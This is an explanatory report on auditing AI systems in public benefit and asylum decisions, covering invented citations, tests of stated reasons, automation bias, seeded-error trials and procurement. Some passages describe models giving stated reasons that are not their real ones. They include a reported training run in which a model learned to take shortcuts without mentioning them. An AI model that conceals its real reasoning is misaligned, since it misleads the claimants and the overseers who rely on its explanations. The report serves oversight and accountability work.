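Well-written reasons don't guarantee a reliable decision. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models contradicted themselves on the same appeal, an expert found the analysis sound on both sides.

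Many recent models also produce a long reasoning text before they answer, which the customer may never see. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 hidden reasoning tokens per case, depending on the prompt. OpenAI charged for these tokens but returned at most a short summary, which was empty in half the cases with the simplest prompt. Raina and colleagues point out that the reasons given in the published assessment may not be the ones that produced the decision.

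For the same reason, an agency should not ask a model to explain an old decision. The model has no memory of the earlier run, so it would read the file and the outcome and write a justification that fits them. The explanation has to come from what the agency recorded when it made the decision.

### One refusal letter, checked three ways

Suppose that in one version of the care worker's file she complained about staffing only on the day she resigned. The invented agency's system refuses the claim and drafts this letter:

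> You resigned because your night shift was understaffed. This is good cause only if you first gave your employer a fair chance to improve the conditions (Administrative Court, judgment of 14 May 2019). You complained on 3 March, the day you resigned. We therefore refuse your claim.

**Do the cited laws and facts exist?** A clerk looks up the judgment cited in the letter and finds that the court issued none on this subject that day. The rule is real, but it comes from a 2016 judgment. The date of the complaint is in the file. Software can check every letter for nonexistent citations, so the agency has no reason to tolerate any. A person still has to check a sample of letters for real judgments that don't support the statements they are cited for, and for facts taken out of context.

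An Indian tax order failed this check on both law and fact. In the Bombay High Court's *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025), a tax officer had set a company's income at 279 million rupees. The company had declared 31 million, according to ThePrint. The officer relied on three rulings that "do not exist at all", as Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* quotes the judges. The order also rejected some of the company's purchases because a supplier had supposedly not answered an enquiry. The case digest *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)* records that the supplier had in fact sent a detailed reply with documents. The court quashed the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. (Invented facts can be as damaging as invented law, as a Canadian refusal that contained made-up job duties shows.)

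An appeal does not necessarily catch the mistake. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India set aside both the judgment of a tribunal that had treated AI-generated material as precedent and the judgment on appeal.

**Does the outcome follow from the stated reasons?** The clerk corrects the citation and gives the letter, without its last sentence, to an official who has not seen the file. The official cannot tell whether the claim should fail, because the law makes an exception if complaining would have been pointless, and the letter does not mention that exception. The file may well show that it does not apply, perhaps because the manager had dealt with an earlier complaint within a week. But someone has to consider the exception before the agency refuses the claim. An official who just adds a sentence to the letter would be inventing a reason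 after the decision.

**Does the outcome change when the decisive fact changes?** The letter gives the late complaint as the decisive fact. In a directional test, the tester replaces it with two complaints in the two months before she left, which would entitle her to benefit. The tester should not simply delete the late complaint, because the system ought to defer if the file does not show when she complained.

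Suppose the system still refuses the claim in 19 of 20 runs. The tester then looks for another cause and notices that the care worker ticked "personal reasons" on the form. Running all four combinations 20 times each gives these numbers of refusals:

| | Ticked "personal reasons" | Ticked "working conditions" |
|---|---|---|
| Complained on the day she left | 20 | 4 |
| Complained twice in the two months before | 19 | 1 |

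By law, the system should refuse every time in the first row and never in the second. But the outcome depends almost entirely on the ticked box and hardly at all on the date of the complaint. The original refusal was right, but the system made it for a reason that the letter does not mention and that has no legal weight once she has explained herself. The same fault would lead the system to refuse other people who complained in good time, and to pay some who never gave their employer a chance.

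This test also helps the agency check what its letter says. Following the Court of Justice's suggestion in Dun & Bradstreet, the agency might want to tell the care worker that she would have received the benefit if she had complained earlier. The table shows that the system would almost certainly have refused her anyway, so that explanation would be untrue.

### When corrections only hide the real reason

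The agency itself may have caused the problem. Suppose earlier drafts openly cited the ticked box, officials rejected them as legally wrong, and the supplier trained the model on the officials' corrections. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the box while still relying on it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a similar case, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The penalty was applied during training, whereas most agencies use written instructions, so the result does not show that a stricter prompt would have the same effect.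 It does show that an improvement in a model's explanations is poor evidence that its decisions have improved. After any correction to the letters, the agency should therefore run the four combinations again.

### How many letters to check

One letter can reveal a fault but not how common it is. To estimate that, the agency could draw 100 refusals at random from its reference cases and change the decisive fact in each. The tester has to make sure no other ground for refusal remains. If a claimant both earned too little and complained too late, removing one ground should not change the outcome, even if both reasons in the letter were real. The tester also has to run each version several times.

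Suppose 88 outcomes change as the law requires and 12 do not. The 95% interval for the share of false or incomplete reasons is then 7% to 20%. If the system refuses about 10,000 claims a year, between 700 and 2,000 people would get a letter that misleads them about why they were refused. The agency should count misleading reasons separately from wrong outcomes, because many of the refusals may be correct.

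A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. If changing the date of the complaint changes the outcome, the date mattered, but the ticked box may have mattered too. The tester should also vary a few facts that the letter does not mention, starting with those that officials know to be tempting shortcuts. The tester needs permission to run altered files, but not the supplier's source code.

### Can software judge the reasons?

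Checking thousands of letters by hand is expensive, so agencies will want to automate some of it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether an explanation is consistent with the rules of CalFresh, California's food aid programme. A language model translates the rules, the agency's explanation and the facts into logical formulas, and a conventional program then checks whether they can all be true together. In one case, the agency stopped a man's benefit because his monthly income of $2,678 exceeded the limit of $2,082. The program found this explanation consistent with the rule.

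The researchers took 50 real appeal cases and made a contradictory version of each by reversing the outcome. They report that the tool told the two kinds apart with an overall accuracy of 97.7%. It was less reliable at identifying which provision a contradictory explanation had violated.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the contradictions were crude. Any official would notice the error in "Your income is too high, so you are eligible." Real letters are more likely to omit an exception, as the care worker's did, and the study did not test for that. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also acknowledge that formulas cannot fully capture vague terms or discretion. The tool could help an agency check income limits and deadlines in every letter, but not whether the stated reasons were the real ones, because a false reason that is consistent with the law would pass.

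Using another language model as a grader is easier, but its judgement needs checking too. Raina and colleagues had three senior law students and three models from different companies rate GPT-5.4's reasoning on the human rights cases. The graders compared it with the court's own reasoning, step by step, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' scores agreed with one another at 0.41, but correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. (These are two different statistics, so the gap is approximate. In both, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.)

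The students' agreement statistic was just 0.09, although 87% of their scores were within one point of each other. Nearly all the scores were high, and the statistic gives little credit for agreement that chance alone would often produce, so the low figure does not necessarily discredit the students as a standard. The study shows that three models can agree with one another without matching the people they are meant to replace. It does not prove that the students were right and the models wrong, because an average of noisy scores is hard for any grader to match. Still, an agency should not accept agreement between automated graders as evidence that its letters are sound.

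The graders did better on simpler questions, matching the students in at least 96% of judgements about whether a required step was present. An agency could let a model check whether each letter covers every element of the legal test, and have officials assess the substance of a sample of letters.

The study also gives a reason not to infer a correct outcome from good reasoning, or good reasoning from a correct outcome. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the court's ruling in 77% to 82% of cases, but always answering "violation" would have been right in 77%. The students rated its reasoning almost as highly when its prediction was wrong (4.20) as when it was right (4.27). The model never cited a paragraph that was missing from the facts it received, so a check for invented citations would have found nothing wrong. But in a case about printed material sent to a Turkish prisoner, it wrote that the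 evidence "strongly supports" finding the restriction unlawful, then went on to the later steps without committing to that finding, which would have settled the case.

### Should a model write the reasons at all?

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, the legal scholars Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) would keep machine-written justifications out of benefit decisions. They imagine a system that scores claims by how closely they resemble successful ones, and a chatbot that then writes an opinion to match the score. They call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs".

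Pasquale and Malgieri argue that a language model only predicts the next word and cannot apply law to facts. This has become harder to defend, because the checklist method that Afane and colleagues tested on Colorado's unemployment law was right in 89% of cases, whether or not that counts as applying law. Their argument about authenticity is stronger because it does not depend on the model's ability, and a more capable model could write a more convincing false reason. Pasquale and Malgieri also observe that writing an opinion can change a judge's mind, since a first impression may not survive the attempt to justify it. A judge who is given a finished draft loses that opportunity to reconsider.

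Pasquale and Malgieri accept some automation. Of about a million people who applied for American disability insurance in one year, 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 had to wait for money they were due. Pasquale and Malgieri would let software grant the most urgent and obvious claims without written reasons, outside the ordinary legal process, but would never let it refuse a plausible one.

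A court can question an official under oath about the reasons for a decision, as happened to Justin Fox over the cancelled humanities grants, whereas a model's answer to the same question would be more generated text. The usual objection is that officials also write their reasons after deciding. An experienced officer may glance at the ticked box, decide to refuse, and only then look for a provision that supports the refusal. Raina and colleagues also compare a model's hidden reasoning to the deliberations of courts, which are not published either. This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that human reasons are always genuine.

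Models have an advantage over officials because an agency can run the same claim through a model twenty times with one fact changed, while an official would remember the first version. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, hopes that AI could make agencies' reasoning easier to check than it is now, and proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards. Eugene Volokh would accept machine-written opinions if experts could not distinguish them from those of human judges, a view that Pasquale and Malgieri report and reject.

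Nevada's unemployment appeals are a good case for comparing these positions because the model drafts the whole ruling and an official signs it.

| | Consequence for Nevada's drafts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquale and Malgieri | Do not use them | Officials' own reasons may be false too, and claimants wait longer |
| Volokh | Use them if experts can't tell them from human rulings | Two contradictory rulings could both pass |
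| Caputo | Use them if the state has audited the system properly | An audit of outcomes alone would miss false reasons |

Granting claims quickly without giving reasons would not work here, because when a claimant wins an appeal, the employer is entitled to know why it lost.

The state's contract requires that state workers judge 90% of the rulings correct. A worker who compares a ruling with the file can notice a wrong citation or a conclusion that does not follow. But reading them, however carefully, cannot show whether the stated ground produced the outcome, even if workers judge every ruling correct.

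Nevada could test this with closed appeals. If the model's draft rules against a claimant because the employer's records show no complaint, the tester adds a complaint to the records and runs the appeal again. If the draft favors the employer because his account is more detailed, the tester makes the claimant's account equally detailed. If the new draft reaches the same result on a new ground, that suggests the model is choosing reasons to fit the outcome.

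Caputo's position is the most useful of the three for an agency, provided that the audit includes this kind of test. Until a system has passed it, the official should first read the file and note the outcome and the decisive findings, and the model should only write the ruling from those notes. The agency would save less time, but the claimant would receive the reasons on which the official decided, and a reviewer could compare the ruling with the notes to check whether the model had added anything.

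## Testing the official and the model together

If an official reviews the model's output, the agency has to test the two together, because the claimant receives their joint decision. An official can sign a decision without comparing it with the file, so the signature shows only that they approved it.

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) recounts the case from the Toronto Star's reporting. The refusal letter described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to do. It also said that the department had used generative AI and that an officer had verified all the generated content. According to haroldbasset's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented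 Job Duties*, which summarises the same reporting, the department insisted that a human had made the decision. It reopened the file at her lawyer's request. The model may have invented the duties, or they may have come from someone else's file, but an officer who compared the letter with her application would have noticed the error within a minute.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for what the output leaves out. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency. But an official who knows about automation bias can still succumb to it. If 97 of the last 100 outputs were right, checking the next one will feel like a waste of time, especially when there is a backlog.

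Michigan's experience shows that some human involvement may achieve little. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which was not a language model, to identify fraud by benefit claimants. The state later found that 85% of the roughly 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. An official had played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were also wrong, which amounts to nearly 10,000 false accusations. The officials may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between the two rates does not show how many errors they prevented.

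### When review adds errors

Suppose the invented agency's model is wrong in 1,500 of 50,000 claims, or 3%. Officials review every output and catch 40% of the errors, which leaves 900. They also wrongly override 1% of the 48,500 correct outputs, which adds 485. The total is now 1,385, so reviewing all 50,000 claims has reduced the number of errors by 115.

If the model makes E errors in N claims, and officials catch a share c of them and wrongly override a share w of the correct outputs, then

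errors after review = E(1 − c) + (N − E)w

Review reduces the total number of errors only if w, the share of correct decisions that officials wrongly overrule, is below cE ÷ (N − E), which is 1.24% here. If a better model made only 500 errors and officials still caught 40% of them, the limit would fall to 0.4%. Officials therefore have to be more careful about overruling a more accurate model.

The total also hides which errors officials remove and which they add. Here are the results for System B, one of the two candidates the agency compared earlier, with the same 40% and 1% and the same fivefold weight on wrongful refusals:

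| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B alone | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| Officials review every output | 577 | 808 | 1,385 | 3,693 |
| Officials review only proposed refusals | 180 | 1,288 | 1,468 | 2,188 |

Reviewing every decision nearly doubles the wrongful refusals. Most claimants are entitled to benefit, so overriding even 1% of the correct grants means refusing 397 people who should have been paid. System B failed one of the agency's two limits on its own. With review it would meet both, even though it would do more harm.

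Having officials review only the proposed refusals does the least harm and means they review 9,100 files instead of 50,000, but it leaves wrongful grants above the agency's 10% limit. The agency can also do this only where the law lets it automate grants. Otherwise, it could have officials review every file but require a second official to agree before anyone turns a proposed grant into a refusal.

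### How caseworkers use a chatbot's advice

A recent randomised experiment with caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles found both kinds of mistake. The caseworkers answered difficult multiple-choice questions about American food aid. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggested answers, and the researchers varied how many of these were correct.

The most accurate suggestions, at least 96% of which were right, raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. The caseworkers would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, so they must have rejected many correct ones. Wrong suggestions also misled them, cutting their accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions that most could answer unaided.

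An agency should not use these percentages in its own calculation, because multiple-choice questions are simpler than case files and these caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. The experiment does show that a model can make its users more accurate on average while making them less accurate on the questions it gets wrong, which an agency would miss if it looked only at the average.

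### A trial with seeded errors

To measure both kinds of mistake, the agency gives its officials real files in which it already knows whether the model's output is right.

1. It takes closed files that already serve as reference cases, so the correct outcome is known.
2. It collects wrong outputs that the system produced in earlier tests. If there are too few, testers write more that imitate its usual faults, such as a summary that leaves out the care worker's complaints about the night shift. Absurd errors would be too easy to catch.
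3. It mixes these with correct outputs at close to the real error rate and hands them out as ordinary work, at the ordinary pace. If half the files contained an error, officials would look much harder than usual.
4. It gives the same files, without any output from the model, to other officials chosen at random.
5. It records each outcome, each override and the reason for it, how long the official spent and which documents they opened.

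The trial files are old cases whose claimants have already received their decisions, so someone has to intercept any new letters. Staff should know that trial files are in circulation, but not which ones. The agency should also promise not to use the results against individual officials, who may otherwise override outputs just to look vigilant.

Suppose the agency has its 50 officers review 2,100 files, after deliberately inserting errors in 100 of the files. The last column applies the results to a year's claims, in which the model makes 1,500 errors.

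| | Right decisions where the model is wrong (100 files) | Right decisions where the model is right (2,000 files) | Expected errors in 50,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials unaided | 80 | 1,889 | about 2,990 |
| Officials with the model | 40 | 1,980 | 1,385 |
| Model alone | 0 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The model more than halves the officials' errors overall. But where it is wrong, they decide correctly half as often as they would without it. This drop from 80 correct decisions to 40 measures their automation bias, which the agency could calculate only because it had an unaided group. Without that group, it might have assumed that officials caught only 40 of the model's 100 errors because those files were hard.

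Even a trial of this size leaves doubt about whether officials using the model do better than the model alone. The 95% interval for the share of errors caught is 31% to 50%. The interval for wrongful overrides, 20 in 2,000, is about 0.65% to 1.5%, which includes the limit of 1.24%. The agency can still be confident that its officials do better with the model than without it.

The review times and document logs help to explain the result. An official who approves a refusal after 40 seconds without opening the claimant's statement has not reviewed the decision, and more time would help. Officials who open the statement and still miss the error may have believed, after reading the summary, that they already understood the case, so more time might not help them.

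The number of overrides is much easier to collect, but it cannot replace this trial. In the example, officials override 1,085 outputs a year, or 2.2%. The number would be the same if they had caught no errors and overridden 1,085 correct outputs.

### What the Home Office tested

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has piloted two tools built on a language model. One summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's country information and summarises what it finds. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both pilots.

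| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

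Of the 26 officials who answered the survey about the summary tool, 23% (probably six people) were not fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office left out the second-phase survey because only six people had replied. Officials logged their own times, and the department chose the participating units based on availability.

A more serious problem is that specialists checked every summary before an official saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials decided those cases in the usual way. If the 334 logged cases were the remaining 91%, the specialists had removed about 33 faulty summaries, which the Home Office needed to find out whether officials notice errors.

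The filtering undermines the department's finding on quality. Reviewers upheld a similar share of sampled decisions with and without the tool, so the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected quality. But officials had received only summaries that a specialist had approved, and could have accepted every one without checking it and still produced much the same result. The evaluation also does not state the sample size, and a small sample could easily miss a real difference.

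The specialists may not have caught every error. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. The official evaluation does not include that figure.

The Home Office looked for over-reliance only by interviewing officials, and none of those asked about the summary tool thought it had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people who rely too much on a computer often don't realise it. The officials in the invented agency's trial might have given the same answer after missing 60 of the 100 errors.

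To its credit, the Home Office called the pilots small and recommended correcting the tools' limitations before a full rollout, with continuous monitoring afterwards.

### The rollout and the dispute over it

All asylum decision-makers received the search tool in July 2025. In March 2026, the campaign group Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). They argued that officials who rely on a summary that omits an important fact may fail to consider relevant evidence, which could make their decisions unlawful. They also thought that failing to tell applicants about the tools was likely to be unlawful. The summaries in the pilot had been hard to check because they didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the tool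 simple.

The barristers found a tension in the department's position, because it is hard to see how the tool saves time if officials carefully read the whole transcript to check each summary. If it does save time, officials are presumably relying on the summary.

Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, gave the government's reply in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament. He announced that the summary tool had become operational on 27 April. He said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for government and Parliament whose lead author works for Open Rights Group, object that nobody requires officials to verify the tools' output against the original. Both statements can be true, since an official can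 read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

The barristers' argument is strong but not conclusive. In the pilot, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Officials told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, so some of the time saved may come from not having to reread a transcript they already knew. The department could settle the question by logging which pages officials open and for how long, which is the kind of audit trail the barristers recommend.

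The Home Office has since had specialists check 203 of the summaries in live use, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which draws on replies to information requests. At the first review, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Of the 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample.

These rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the two checks may not have measured the same thing. The pilot's specialists removed summaries with missing information. In the later check, a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on that alone does not make it fail. A summary could therefore pass even if it omits the one incident on which the claim depends.

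Open Rights Group criticises the department for checking only about 0.3% of the summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that this figure is based on an estimated 70,000 cases between April and July. The percentage hardly matters for estimating an error rate, and 203 summaries are enough to show a serious problem if specialists chose them at random. But checking so few does little to protect individual applicants, because nearly all the faulty summaries reach an official unchecked.

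Officials seem to report few of the faulty summaries. If there were 70,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, about 10,500 faulty ones would have reached officials in four months. Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting errors received seven reports. He points out that voluntary reporting always misses a lot, so officials may have noticed many errors and corrected for them without reporting them. A seeded-error trial would have shown the agency how often officials noticed errors.

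The government has conceded little. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had ended and that applicants are not specifically told about the use of AI. In October, Open Rights Group's report on its investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, found no plans for an independent audit. Later that month, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reported that the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year. The Home Office told WIRED that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" and that it would publish updated evaluations.

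Open Rights Group also calculated that monthly asylum decisions had fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same period in 2025. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all have contributed, so this does not show that the tool slowed anyone down. But the department cannot cite faster decisions as proof that the 23-minute saving continued after the rollout.

### Making errors easier to catch

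If officials miss too many errors, the agency can change what they see. The barristers suggest replacing the summary with an index, such as a note that paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 of an interview mention torture. An index can also omit something, but the official then reads the applicant's own words. For the care worker, it would list the passages she wrote about staffing and her complaints.

The agency can also have officials record their own findings before they see the model's recommendation. If the two differ, the official rereads the relevant document, and a second official decides any refusal. This takes longer, but it lets the agency compare the two on every live claim. The agency still needs seeded errors, because an official who reads only a faulty summary will agree with a recommendation based on the same summary.

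Any such change needs a new trial, and the combined results must meet the limits the agency set for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. If the law requires an official to decide, the agency can't abolish the review after a poor result. It has to give officials more time or better access to the file, or stop showing them the model's recommendation.

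## Getting evidence from suppliers and keeping it for courts and auditors

In April 2025, the Canadian province of Ontario set up an approved list of 20 suppliers of "AI scribes", systems that record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. Before approving them, the provincial purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had each bidder's system write notes on two simulated consultations. Medical professionals found errors in the notes of all 20 approved suppliers. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, 12 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine produced notes with invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

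Supply Ontario approved them anyway, because accuracy hardly affected the score:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for controls against bias | 130 | 25% |
| Security | 93 | 18% |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 10% |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% |
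| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% |

A bidder needed 371 of the 530 points overall, with no minimum for any single criterion. It could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reach 407.

The accuracy test was also weak. Supply Ontario sent all the bidders the same two recordings, and a system that makes a serious error in a fifth of its notes would get both notes right 64% of the time. The bidders produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors did not report any cheating, but they pointed out that a bidder could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes. If a system makes an error in half its runs, a bidder that runs each recording five times and submits the best result will have two clean notes 94% of the time. The systems may therefore be less accurate than they appeared in the test.

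Supply Ontario took the suppliers' word for much of the rest. Eleven of the 20 submitted no independent security report or certificate, and five submitted no assessments of security threats and privacy, although all declared that they had the necessary documents. Bidders had to describe how they controlled bias, but not provide test results. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, two family doctors who research health technology call this reliance on suppliers' own statements the audit's most significant finding. They add that journalists have since found one approved supplier using testimonials from doctors who don't exist.

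The responsible minister replied that the errors occurred only in testing and that doctors always review the notes, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. The auditor general answered that her own doctor was already using such a tool. Review is a poor reason to accept weak testing, because reviewers miss errors, and Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the system that they had checked a note.

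Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements in the first stage of the process also counted, though bidders had certified their own compliance with those. It did agree to set minimum marks in future. A minimum mark for accuracy matters more than a weight because it excludes any system that falls below it, whatever else the system offers. But Supply Ontario's explanation of the new minimums mentions only security and privacy.

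### What to demand before signing

An agency that buys a system to summarise or assess claims could easily repeat these mistakes. To avoid the first mistake, the invented agency states its limits for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants in the invitation to bid, and excludes any system that exceeds either. It then compares the remaining systems on price and service.

The agency also runs the test itself, on closed files that no bidder has seen. It has about 2,500 labelled files for the final test and should not send them to every bidder, because a supplier could keep any file that reaches its servers. It can choose the best bidder using 400 other files, then test that bidder's system on the 2,500. The contract takes effect only if the system passes. The second test also gives a better estimate of the system's performance, because the top score among five bidders on 400 files is probably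 due partly to luck. Agency staff operate the system, decide in advance how many times to run each file, and save every output.

The supplier should also hand over the raw, case-by-case results of its own tests. A summary figure is not enough, because two systems with the same error rate can differ widely in wrongful refusals. With the raw results, the agency can count each kind of error, compare groups of claimants and see which outcomes change between runs. The agency has to require these results in the contract, because the AI Act does not guarantee access to them.

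The contract should specify the exact version of the model, its settings and the software that retrieves documents. It should forbid the supplier to change any of these without the agency's written approval. Many suppliers build their products on another company's model and can't keep it running after that company withdraws it. Before signing, the agency should ask when the model is due to retire and who will pay for testing its successor.

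A month's notice of a new version is too short, and three months is more realistic. If the new version changes 6% of outcomes, as in the earlier example, officials have to read 150 of the 2,500 files, which takes 75 hours at half an hour each. The agency then still has to compare groups, check the reasons and repeat the trial with officials. Because the supplier may have to fix a security flaw overnight, the contract can allow urgent fixes if the supplier reports them at once and the agency may suspend the system until it has tested the fix.

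Auditors, courts and the experts they appoint need the same access as the agency, including permission to run altered files through the system. This right has to bind the supplier's subcontractors and outlast the contract, because an appeal may reach a judge after the agency has changed supplier.

A small town may reasonably doubt that a large technology company will accept such terms. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) acknowledges the imbalance between suppliers, often large American companies, and the people who lead digital work in government. Towns can buy jointly or through a central purchasing body that negotiates and tests for all of them. A poor test by a body like Supply Ontario does so much damage because many buyers rely on it. If a supplier still refuses to let anyone test its system, the agency has no evidence that the system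 works and should buy something else.

### What the evidence file contains

The evidence file is the dated collection of test results, documents and approvals on which the agency relied when it put the system into use. Each item should support a claim that the agency may later have to prove:

| Item | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Legal opinion and list of the elements of the legal test | The law allows this use, and the agency knew which conditions applied |
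| Every version of the prompt, with its author and dates | The agency gave the model the right legal question |
| Every version of the documents the system could retrieve | The system used the law in force on the day |
| Model version, settings and the supplier's notices of changes | The system in use is the one the agency tested |
| Reference cases, with each official's label and the lawyer's ruling | Qualified people settled the right answers without seeing the model's |
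| Error limits, signed before the test | Nobody adjusted the pass mark to fit the result |
| Raw results of all tests, including failed ones | The reported error rate is not the best of many attempts |
| Comparisons between groups, and a list of groups the agency could not test | The agency looked for discrimination and knows where it could not |
| Tests of the stated reasons, and the trial with seeded errors | Letters give the real grounds, and officials catch mistakes |
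| Log of each claim | The agency can show how it decided this one |
| Dissenting advice, with the answer to it | Whoever approved the system knew the objections |
| Signed decision to go live | A named official accepted the remaining risks |

A pass means little if nobody knows how many attempts came before it, yet staff will be tempted to leave out failed tests because they look bad and the team has usually fixed the fault. A system that wrongly refuses exactly 2% of entitled claimants should fail, but it would pass the agency's test on 2,000 entitled claimants about 2% of the time. If the supplier may try ten times, with new files each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about one in six.

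Dissenting advice is just as uncomfortable to keep, but filing each written objection with a written answer makes it harder for an agency to ignore a warning like the one government lawyers gave before Robodebt. It also lets an auditor judge whether the answer was adequate. If an agency records no objections to a system that will decide 50,000 claims a year, it probably consulted few people.

The decision to go live should state which types of claim and which version of the system it covers, what the tests found and which weaknesses remain. It should also have an expiry date, so that someone has to review the evidence again. To show later that nobody has altered the file, the agency can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes, and deposit the hash with the audit office on the day it signs the decision.

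### One refusal, two years later

Suppose the agency refuses the care worker's claim in May. In its letter, the agency says she never gave her employer a chance to improve staffing on the night shift. She loses her first appeal, and two years later a judge asks the agency how it reached its decision. By then the supplier has withdrawn the model, and the official who signed the letter has left.

A clerk looks up the log for her claim. It contains the documents as they arrived, the exact text the model received, the model's full output, the version numbers of the model, prompt and guidance, a record of what the official opened, and the letter. The reason in the letter matches the output, so nobody changed it afterwards. The guidance was the version in force that May. But the care worker's statement ran to two pages, and the text the model received stops at the end of the first, so it leaves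 out what she wrote on the second page, that she had reported the problem twice. The official spent 50 seconds on the claim and never opened her statement.

The agency can now tell the judge that neither the model nor the official read about her complaints. It will rightly lose the case, but it can search its logs for other claims in which the model received fewer pages than the claimant sent, and reopen those refusals. If it had kept only the claim file and the letter, it would have a two-page statement that mentions the complaints and a letter that denies them, and it could only guess whether the model, the prompt or the scanner was at fault.

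Running the claim again on a newer model would not have answered the judge's question. The new model might grant the claim, which would suggest that the refusal was wrong but would not show how it came about. If the agency uses an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone may download, it can store a copy and repeat the old run, although different hardware may produce slightly different text. This is an advantage, but not much of a reason to choose a less accurate model, because most claims never reach a court, and most questions about those that do can be answered from the saved input and output.

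The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been far too short here. The agency should keep each log for as long as anyone can challenge or reopen the decision. Data protection law requires a reason for keeping personal data that long, and appeals are a good one, provided the agency restricts access and sets a deletion date. Storage costs are no obstacle, because at five megabytes per claim, a year's logs take up 250 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

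### What courts have said about secrecy

The evidence is of little use to a claimant if the agency or its supplier is allowed to keep it secret. Courts in three countries have ruled on such secrecy in cases about conventional software.

Dutch authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project such as a livestock farm would deposit on protected nature areas, and granted or refused permits on that basis. Opponents of the permits could not check the calculations, and in May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that this put them at an unfair disadvantage. If a decision rests wholly or partly on an automated process, the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind it, in full, in good time and without waiting for a request.

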